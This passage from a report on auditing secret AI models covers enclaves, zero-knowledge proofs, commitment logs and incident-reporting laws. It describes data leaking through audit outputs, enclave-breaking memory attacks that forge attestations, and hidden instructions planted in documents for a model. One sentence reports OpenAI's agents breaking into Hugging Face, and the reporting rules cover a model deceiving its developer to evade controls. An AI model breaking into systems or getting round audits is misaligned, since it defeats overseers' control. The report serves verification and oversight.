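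A measurement is of little use unless someone knows which program produces it. An independent engineer has to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same measurement, a kind of code matching the Huawei centre couldn't do at scale. If the software builds identically every time, anyone can repeat the check, and one person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for those. But every customer gets the same microcode, which makes it hard for the machine's operator to use it against one victim.

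The measured program must also be safe to run. If an enclave still accepts remote logins, an administrator can wait until the other parties have checked the attestation, then log in and change the code. Enclave software must therefore leave out many ordinary features, including keyboard support, screen output and most ways of sending data out.

### The triage model in an enclave

In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a group at Cambridge University turned this machinery into a protocol for auditing AI models. In their version the auditor supplies both the test code and the test data. An audit of the triage model would involve three parties, because the test documents belong to the agency:

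1. The auditor writes the scoring code and shows it to the agency, which needs to know how the code will use its intercepts.
2. The enclave starts up with a general-purpose program whose source code all three parties can read, and each party checks the attestation. On an air-gapped network, someone has to carry in the chip maker's certificates.
3. The company loads the adapted weights, through a cleared employee because they are classified. The agency loads the documents, along with its analysts' decisions about which ones are priorities. The auditor loads the scoring code.
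4. The enclave decrypts the three packages, records a fingerprint of each and runs the test. It runs the code in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code from interfering with the measurements.
5. One score comes out, such as "0 misses in 299 priority documents", with an attestation that ties it to the three fingerprints. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is lost.

The legislative committee could then be confident that the model in a particular weights file had missed none of the documents in a particular set, even though committee members had seen neither the weights nor the documents. The scoring code can apply a fixed threshold, so the attestation would cover the threshold too.

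Schnabl and colleagues publish each attestation in a log that nobody can edit without detection. For the triage model, the log could be readable only by the committee's cleared members. The log would make it harder for the agency to test 14 samples and report only the best result, but only if the program logs each run before it starts. Whoever hosts an enclave can always switch it off, so without that entry they could stop a run that was going badly and leave no trace.

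The enclave can't verify that the agency loaded the right documents. If the agency hands over 299 messages that the model has already flagged, the hardware will sign a perfect score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar problem for a public funder that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The funder wants to hide the model and its marking scheme from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. Bicakci would give each proposal a signed record containing fingerprints of the submitted file, the cleaned-up text that the model processed, the model and marking scheme, and the score. An appeal board could use the record to confirm that the approved model had processed the whole proposal, but not that the score was fair.

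The agency could similarly fingerprint each intercept when it arrives, which would expose later changes. To show that the sample is random, the enclave would have to draw it from the complete list of fingerprints before the analysts began reading. The analysts would still have to read about 300,000 messages, because no hardware can determine what counts as a priority document.

Bicakci also worries about applicants who hide instructions to the model in a proposal, for instance in white text on a white page. People who suspect that an agency is intercepting their messages could hide instructions in them too. An enclave would run the model on such a message as specified and sign the model's answer, even if the hidden instructions had made it wrong.

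### Slow and expensive without a GPU

The Cambridge prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they compressed its weights to four bits each, a quarter of the usual size.

| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
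|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compressed | Compressed | Uncompressed |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on an exam-style test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, running the audit in an enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Their reported figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU without an enclave. Most of the difference came from doing without a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, partly because it required renting a larger machine.

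If the triage model ran at the same speed and each message had 200 tokens, testing 299 documents would take about nine hours and cost less than $4. Running the model on all 300,000 messages to check how many it flags would take one enclave more than a year and cost about $3,500. For that check, the agency could use many enclaves at once or test a smaller sample.

The compression is a bigger problem than the cost. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the uncompressed one on the exam-style test. Some of that gap may be chance, since the same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% across three set-ups, and some may be because the uncompressed model, which ran on a GPU, could read longer prompts. Still, the two models can clearly give different answers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest compressing the model inside another enclave, which signs a statement that the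 compressed model came from the original. That wouldn't prove that both models miss the same documents, so an agency that tests a compressed triage model should also use the compressed version for the real work.

GPU enclaves reduce both problems. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished version on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. Nvidia puts the slowdown at less than 5%. The two later trials repeat Nvidia's figure, but neither has published its own measurement.

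### The OpenMined trials

OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, free software for running computations on data that their owners don't want to share. In 2024 it tested an H100 enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude, and the institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset, so the test put little at risk.

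Each side first published a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write test code without seeing the real material. Both sides read and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and the result went only to the researcher who had started the run. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

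The trial showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together, but it couldn't show that either would trust the enclave with a real secret. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model already on sale. It ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, alongside an Intel enclave. The two evaluators were AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI tests. MLCommons had held these prompts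 in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

| Trial | What the model's owner supplied | What the evaluator supplied | Who saw the results | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2, from Anthropic | Five rows of public data | The researcher who started the run | No real secrets were involved |
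| AVERI, 2026 | Gemini's weights and the code to run them | MLCommons' reserve prompts | AVERI, whose staff judged the answers | The weights from AVERI; the prompts and answers from Google DeepMind |
| Singapore institute, 2026 | The same | Its own prompts | The Singapore institute | The weights from the institute; the prompts and answers from Google DeepMind |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms who could see what. Staff of the organisations involved wrote the technical report jointly. It gives no scores, so the trials are evidence about the method but not about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

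The report also includes weaknesses that the announcement left out. In principle, each side reads all the code before approving it. A developer's code may contain trade secrets, so PySyft lets the developer black out some passages, and a tool then checks that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google couldn't rewrite its software to fit that scheme within the project. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some code inside the enclave had been neither read nor checked against the list.

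Nobody outside Google could reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, although its source is public, because each build includes Google's private signing keys. Google also owned the machine, supplied code that the evaluators had not read, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, and it wanted a good score. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and getting caught would have hurt it far more than a few leaked test questions would have helped. But the evaluators were relying on that incentive as well as on the cryptography.

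Larger models will be harder to test this way because they run on many GPUs, and the timing of messages between chips can reveal details of a model's design. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected GPUs as the next step, and say that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to double-blind tests than computing costs. They hope an evaluator will eventually need to check only something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show beside a secure address.

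### White-box tests through a controlled interface

The Gemini trials protected the questions, but AVERI had only black-box access, so it could not look inside the model for a hidden objective or a back door. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to do that in an enclave. The weights stay inside, and the auditor works through an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which returns measurements of the model's internal activity without revealing the weights. Everything that leaves the enclave then passes through further controls that limit how much an auditor could extract.

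An auditor who suspected the triage model of treating messages about the president's critics differently could use such an interface. The auditor would send in two sets of similar messages, only one of them about the critics, and have the enclave train a small classifier to tell the sets apart, as in the test for political pandering. The enclave would release only the classifier's success rate. A high rate would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove that the model treated the messages differently, because a model can recognise a subject without acting on it.

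The proposal describes three ways to set up the facility, each of which spreads trust differently among the parties. According to the proposal, the protected hardware is ready for use, but engineers have yet to build and test the interface. It recommends a small pilot facility. In the auditing games, the auditors succeeded by trying one method after another. A fixed interface that offers only approved measurements could exclude the one that would have found the problem, and better engineering may not remove this drawback.

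### Why the output has to be small

Encryption protects the data inside an enclave, but an audit program has to output a result, and a dishonest program can hide secret data in that result. For example, an auditor's code could return "pass" if a certain name appears in the intercepts and "fail" if it doesn't, which would look like an ordinary test result. With 20 such answers, the auditor could pick out one name from a list of a million, because there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations.

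Audit code can leak records even when it isn't malicious. If the triage model misses two of 299 documents, but only one after the auditor removes a document, anyone who knows both scores knows that the model missed the removed document. A list of such documents would be valuable to an adversary.

Weights are much safer from this sort of theft because there is much more to steal. A compressed model with 8 billion weights takes up about 32 billion bits. A score between 0 and 299 carries about 8 bits (log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2), so copying out the whole model this way would take nearly 4 billion runs. White-box tests are riskier because they can expose far more data per run. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main internal values for a single token amount to 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about 2 million bits at the usual precision. Even ordinary answers can reveal some of a model's weights. In 2024, Nicholas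 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only paid queries.

The parties can limit how much secret data the audit's results leak by fixing the form of the result in advance, capping the number of runs, and refusing tests on very small groups of documents. They also have to control less obvious outputs, such as error messages and how long the program takes, since either can be used to leak data.

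Each limit on what leaves the enclave makes the audit less informative. Adding random noise to the score would hide whether the model had missed a particular document. But if the noise can shift the count by two, the auditor can't distinguish no misses from two, and needs a larger sample to support the same claim. The committee would learn far more from separate miss rates for ten languages than from one overall rate, but a malicious program could then hide data in ten numbers instead of one. The agency should probably accept that risk, provided its own staff have read the code. In the AVERI trial, the model's full answers left the enclave, which was reasonable because anyone could already buy answers from the same model.

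### Which parts still depend on trust

**The chip maker** holds the keys behind every certificate. If it lost them, or if a government forced it to misuse them, someone could forge an attestation for an enclave that didn't exist. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon both designed the enclave and owned the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each relying party can choose which to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because an attacker who breaks any one enclave gets the weights and the documents. An agency would therefore use one maker if it worried mostly about secrecy, but a committee more concerned with cheating would want several.

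The audit code may be wrong. An attestation shows which program produced the score, but a program that counts a missed document as a success will make the same error inside an enclave. The more of the code the auditor keeps secret from the company, the fewer people can find such errors.

Verifying that **the audited model is the one in use** has been a problem for almost every method so far. Schnabl and colleagues have the best solution yet. After the audit, the everyday system also runs in an enclave. Before accepting any work, this enclave fetches the audit record, computes the fingerprint of the weights it has received, and stops if the fingerprint doesn't match the record. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit score. In their example, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court after an accident which audited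 model was controlling the car.

With the triage model, this would catch an official who swapped the weights, and also one who changed the threshold, if the enclave applied it. But the agency would have to run its daily traffic through enclaves, and the attestations would cover only messages that reached them. They would not show whether a rule elsewhere in the system discarded short messages. The committee also could not rule out a second, unaudited model working on other messages, because an attestation is evidence only about the machine that produced it. Someone with access to the agency's logs would have to look for that.

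### Attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025, university researchers in Europe and the United States published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker opens the server and puts a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two costs less than $1,000.

WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all exploited a compromise in how server chips protect memory. To encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, the chips turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, and they don't fully check whether someone has put back an older copy. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the scrambled data as it passed between the processor and memory, then used the repetitions to work out secret keys. Battering RAM behaved like a normal memory module while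 the machine started, then redirected the processor to different memory. It therefore got past the startup memory check that AMD had introduced to stop an earlier attack, BadRAM.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the attackers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Read and change data in Intel's enclaves; get around AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Steal the key that signs attestations |
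| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Steal secret keys, including Intel's attestation keys, and forge attestations |

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protected GPUs without reading the GPUs' own memory. With stolen Intel keys, the researchers could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one with a genuine Nvidia GPU attached. Anyone who checked the attestations would have sent their weights or questions to a machine whose owner could read everything.

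Intel and AMD replied that they had not promised their enclaves would withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. The makers do fix flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone. AMD already had patches for StackWarp, one such flaw in its enclaves, when German researchers disclosed it in January 2026.

The makers' answer is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents an enclave from a large cloud company worries about hackers and perhaps a rogue administrator, but much less about the company sending a technician to attach wires to the server.

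### When the audited party owns the machine

In an audit, the person with physical access to the server may work for the organisation being audited. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. TEE.fail had already shown that the machine's owner could break them without the chip maker's help, and one of the technologies it broke, Intel's TDX, is the one Google used in the Gemini trials. The trials therefore offered weaker protection against a determined attempt by Google to break the enclave than the report suggests. They still offered good protection against accidental leaks into training data, which is a common problem and perhaps the more important one.

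An owner who breaks an enclave can read the data sealed inside it or forge an attestation. If Google were dishonest, it would mainly want to read the sealed prompts so that it could train its next model on them. The agency with the triage model already has the documents and a copy of the weights, so it would gain little by reading them. It would gain more by forging an attestation for a test that never took place or that the model failed. A forged attestation would be worse than an unsigned summary because the committee would have more reason to believe it.

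An attestation identifies a chip but normally doesn't reveal who has access to it, so the parties have to settle that themselves. They could place the machine in a building that neither the agency nor the company controls, although classified documents limit the choice. The auditor could also buy the server from an ordinary supplier, inspect it, seal the case and install it in the agency's secure facility, in a room that opens only with two keys. The legislative committee's staff could hold one of the keys. The staff would need clearances to enter the building, but they wouldn't have to read any intercepts or understand the model, so they would be much easier to find than cleared AI auditors. They would have to guard the room for as long as the enclave was in use, which is manageable for a single test but harder for a system that runs every day. A zero-knowledge proof would make it unnecessary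 to guard the hardware against tampering with the result, but it would take much more computation.

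## Cryptographic proofs about hidden models and data

The security of cryptographic proofs depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard to solve. Opening a computer therefore doesn't help anyone forge a proof, whereas the owner of a machine can break into an enclave and forge its signature. These proofs start with a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes some data at a particular moment without revealing them. Commitments are also useful on their own.

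### A committed log of 10,000 decisions

Suppose the agency keeps a log of 10,000 triage decisions, each with a message number, the model's score and whether the model flagged the message. It computes a fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one 32-byte fingerprint is left. Engineers call this structure a Merkle tree. The agency gives the last fingerprint to the legislative committee, which can't learn anything about the messages from it.

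The auditor then picks 300 entries at random. For each one, the agency shows the entry and up to 14 other fingerprints, which are enough to recompute the final fingerprint. If someone has changed the entry, the result won't match the fingerprint the committee holds.

If officials altered 2% of the entries (200 of them) after the commitment, the chance that the auditor's sample contains none of these is

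(9,800 ÷ 10,000) × (9,799 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,501 ÷ 9,701) ≈ 0.002

The auditor therefore catches at least one alteration about 99.8% of the time. The same sample has only a 26% chance of including an altered entry if ten were altered, and a 3% chance if only one was, so an official who wanted to hide one miss would probably succeed. An auditor with the whole log could recompute the last fingerprint in under a second and detect any change, so sampling makes sense mainly when the agency won't show the auditor everything.

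The auditor cannot detect changes officials made before the commitment, because the fingerprint will match the false entries. The software should therefore commit automatically, perhaps every hour, before anyone knows which decisions will look bad. The agency must also not know which 300 entries the auditor will pick, and it should add a secret random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, someone with the fingerprint of a very short entry could fingerprint every possible entry until one matched.

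### How to prove a computation without showing it

Opening a log entry reveals its contents, but a zero-knowledge proof could let the agency prove something about committed data while keeping the data secret. To prove that a model gave a certain answer, the prover commits to the model's weights and publishes its architecture. It then proves that running the model with those weights on a given input produces the claimed output. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights or running the model.

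Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that many systems prove these sums with a method called sumcheck. It works as follows for a prover that has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17:

1. The prover sends the totals of the two pairs, 8 and 9. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
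2. The two totals define a straight line, 8 + x, which equals 8 when x is 0 and 9 when x is 1. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, where the line's value is 18.
3. The prover combines the pairs in the same way, multiplying the first by 1 − 10 and the second by 10. This gives 3 × (−9) + 2 × 10 = −7 and 5 × (−9) + 7 × 10 = 25. The verifier checks that they add up to 18.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, which combines these two into one: (−7) × (1 − 4) + 25 × 4 = 121. The prover uses the commitment to prove that the original four numbers give 121 when combined this way.

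A prover that falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a wrong line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the verifier would miss the false claim at that step only if it happened to pick the crossing point. Real systems make this unlikely by choosing from a very large range of numbers, about 2¹²⁴ in one recent case. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The totals 8 and 9 reveal something about the secret numbers, so a zero-knowledge version hides those totals with random values.

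Producing the proof takes a lot of computation and memory because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the network. Proof software also works with exact whole numbers, some of them 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. For functions that aren't simple sums, the prover has to look up values in large tables. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. An 80-gigabyte chip could do this only by processing the layers one at a time.

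The whole-number arithmetic also changes the model slightly. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, converted the open model Qwen2.5-32B to whole numbers and found that it chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Performance may suffer less than that figure implies, because two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests after conversion. Still, as with a compressed model, the agency would have to do its real work with the version it tested.

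### The latest proving speeds

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zkSNARKs to prove test results. These are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer runs its private model on a public test set and publishes the score with proofs of the model's outputs. A customer can then confirm that one fixed set of weights achieved the claimed accuracy or fairness.

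The method worked on real models, but proofs for large language models were still very slow. According to *DiFR* (2025), one system took about 2,646 seconds per token on Meta's Llama 2 7B, and another, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes per run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Since a model runs once for every token it writes, *DiFR* estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, and called the approach impractical.

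Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once instead of repeating the work for each token. Two from November 2026 made proofs for large models much faster.

| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
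| Size of proof | Under 200 kilobytes | About 135 megabytes | About 19 megabytes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a company's secret weights, so Solberg recommends it for open models.

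Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights hidden. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or help check that companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. Anthropic called the system "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

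Solberg, who is describing a competitor, points out some gaps in FlashProve. By default, a proof covers only the single token the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices between tokens, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. The researchers have a computer-checked proof that the protocol is secure, but they only tested the programs that implement it, so a bug could let a false proof through.

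The triage model would need only one token per message if it answered "flag" or "ignore". *Maverick* (2026), which describes a different verification method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof. For a triage model of the same size, proving 300 decisions would take about five hours one at a time, or less than an hour in batches of 24. At the batched rate, proving the decisions on all 300,000 messages in the random sample would take one GPU about a month.

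Agencies without modern GPUs would have a harder time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that an ordinary processor took almost nine minutes to prove a run of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on 16 tokens.

FlashProve is designed for users who know what they asked, and South and colleagues' method assumes that the verifier can see the test questions. The legislative committee isn't allowed to see the intercepts, so it would need either a proof that hid the intercepts as well as the weights or a cleared auditor to check the proofs on its behalf. The auditor wouldn't need to see the weights, which might make the company more willing to cooperate.

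### Proofs about training

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system for checking claims about how a model was trained, such as the claim that its training data contained no medical records. The developer commits to its training data and finished weights, then proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then send in a program, such as one that counts medical records, and receive the result with a proof that the program ran on what the developer committed to. The developer can't substitute a cleaned copy of the data, because training on that copy wouldn't have produced the same weights.

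ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against harmful examples planted in the data before the commitment. The bigger problem is proving time, since each training step starts from the result of the last one and the proof has to cover them all. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZkAudit needs 328 seconds per step for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. Another system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds per step for one with 10.1 million. A frontier model can have more than ten thousand times as many parameters, and training it takes a huge number of steps.

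Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, which proves this kind of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slowest rate, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. A newer system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step using two to four GPUs, and can combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate.

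Such a proof could link the adapted triage model to the weights the company delivered, which a fingerprint can't do. If the agency had trained only an add-on, it could prove that the triage model consists of the delivered weights plus an add-on trained on a committed set of intercepts. The company could then confirm, without seeing any intercepts, that the agency had started from the right model.

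Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation a training proof requires by proving only how well a finished model predicts test texts. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the texts, and the developer then proves the result. Because the developer commits first, it can't tune the model to the test. The auditor could also use this protocol to run a membership inference test on a single medical record, but the result would be only statistical evidence of whether the model was trained on that record. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

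A proof would take an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This estimate comes from timing individual operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer.

### Checking a sample of the work

Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE system applies the idea of the committed log to fine-tuning. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed it for a customer who sends training data to a cloud company and never sees the model's weights. It works in three steps:

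1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the starting model.
2. During training, it divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and commits to them.
3. After training, the customer chooses some blocks. A secure enclave repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares its results with the saved ones.

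This made training 11% to 28% slower on a model with 14 billion parameters and 18% to 36% slower on one with 8 billion. Storage may be a bigger burden, because training the larger model on 2,048 examples produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records. The enclave took between half a minute and two minutes to check one block of that model.

If the customer checks a share π of the blocks and the company has tampered with k of them, the chance of detection is roughly

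1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

The customer therefore has a good chance of catching tampering that affects many blocks. Jin and colleagues calculated these figures for the smaller model:

| What the company did | Share of all blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
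| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 10%, all from blocks that read the examples | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

In the last case only one block is wrong, so the chance of finding it equals the share of blocks checked. Comparing the two figures for replaced examples shows how much a customer gains by knowing what to look for. The company must not learn the customer's plan before it has committed to all its results, so checking is safest if it starts only after training ends.

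AFTUNE also depends on the enclave being unbroken, but the cloud company owns the machine and could break the enclave with attacks like those of 2025. AFTUNE therefore protects well against a company that cuts corners, but much less well against one prepared to attack its own hardware.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use sampling to check a model's answers without an enclave. The company commits to every internal value the model computed. The verifier picks one output value and checks that the values feeding into it produce it, then picks one of those and repeats the check until it reaches the input. If the company had used a very different model, some step would almost certainly fail.

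Preparing such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But the proof reveals some of the weights, and the argument for its security rests partly on experiments in which two natural ways of faking the internal values failed. A cleverer one might work. The method is meant to catch a company that has secretly switched to a substantially different model, as in the audits where a platform shows the auditor a fair model and its users a biased one.

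*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that others may want to recheck later, and sampling for large volumes of routine work. The agency could use a full proof for the test on 299 documents and sampling for its daily traffic.

### Nuclear warheads

The nearest precedent for using zero-knowledge proofs between states that distrust each other comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector needs to know that an object a country has offered for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country can't let foreigners see its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, which they called the template. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the idea using photographic film:

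1. The host country secretly exposes two films to the negative of the template's image and seals each in a box.
2. The inspector decides which box goes behind the template and which behind the object being tested.
3. Radiation passes through both objects and adds an ordinary image to each negative.
4. If the objects match, both films turn a uniform grey, which reveals nothing about the design.

A country offering a fake could prepare one film to suit it, but would fail the round if the inspector put that film behind the template. The fake therefore has at most an even chance of passing one round, and less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten.

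Sébastien Philippe, Goldston and two colleagues tested the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They fired neutrons at arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes and recorded the neutrons with detectors that form bubbles when hit. The detectors contained no electronics, so neither side had to worry about hidden software. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposed a version using slower neutrons, but tested it only in computer simulations.

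Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, ran a tabletop exercise on the method in 2015, but there is no public record of its use in a real inspection. The arms treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but never required inspectors to confirm that an individual warhead was genuine. The method therefore shows that verification can be possible despite secrecy, but not that rival governments would accept the result.

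### What the auditor still has to check

Even if the warhead method works, both sides need a template they agree is real. One suggestion is to let inspectors choose it from a missile already on duty, where a country would be unlikely to keep a fake. An auditor also needs reason to believe that **the committed data are genuine and complete**. Fingerprinting each intercept on arrival would expose later changes but not missing messages. To detect such gaps, the auditor could compare the number of messages in the log with the number the interception equipment recorded. If the equipment recorded 10,400 and the log contains 10,000, the agency has to explain the missing 400.

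The auditor must also judge whether **the test measures the right thing**. If analysts mistakenly label a priority document as unimportant and the model ignores it, the agency can prove that the model agrees with the analysts even though both are wrong. Other cleared analysts would have to reread some of the documents to discover the mistake.

Finally, **the proved model may not be the only one running**. The auditor can reduce this risk by combining a committed log with zero-knowledge proofs. Each day the agency commits to its triage decisions, and the auditor then picks 300 for the agency to prove came from the approved model. If another model had made 2% of the decisions differently, the auditor would have about a 99.8% chance of finding at least one that the agency couldn't prove. But the agency could keep a second model's decisions out of the log. To detect that, the auditor would need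 to get the equipment's own message counts from someone other than the officials who keep the log.

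## Reporting and investigating incidents that are secret

Even if an agency can prove that it ran the approved model, it may learn of a serious fault only when something goes wrong. Suppose an ally tells the agency about an arms shipment that the agency's analysts never noticed. An analyst searches the stored intercepts and finds three messages about the shipment, none of which the triage model had flagged. The logs show that an official had raised the model's threshold for flagging messages a month earlier.

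A legislative committee will hear about a failure in a secret AI system only if an analyst recognises it as a failure of the system and reports it to someone outside the office that runs the model. An investigator then has to get the logs before anyone deletes them, and the agency has to allow the findings to be shared outside it. The new laws on AI incidents deal mostly with reporting, setting out which failures a company must disclose, to whom and how soon.

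### What AI companies must report

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the riskiest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, and enforceable since August |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Largely the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
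| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public gets | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | A yearly report from the new office | No required account of individual incidents |
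| National security | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity and gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Largely follows California | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Californians can't obtain the reports through public-records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. The law also protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority, though it can't authorise them to reveal classified information.

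The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the duty to report an incident depends on the wording of the rules. The break-in killed nobody, so in California the duty would probably depend on the clause about deception. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for or against applying it to the break-in. The European code is clearer, because it gives its signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

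The triage model's failure triggers none of these duties. The company doesn't know about it, California's law excludes the lawful activities of the federal government, and the European Union's law excludes systems used only for national security. Any duty to report the failure would have to come from the agency's own rules.

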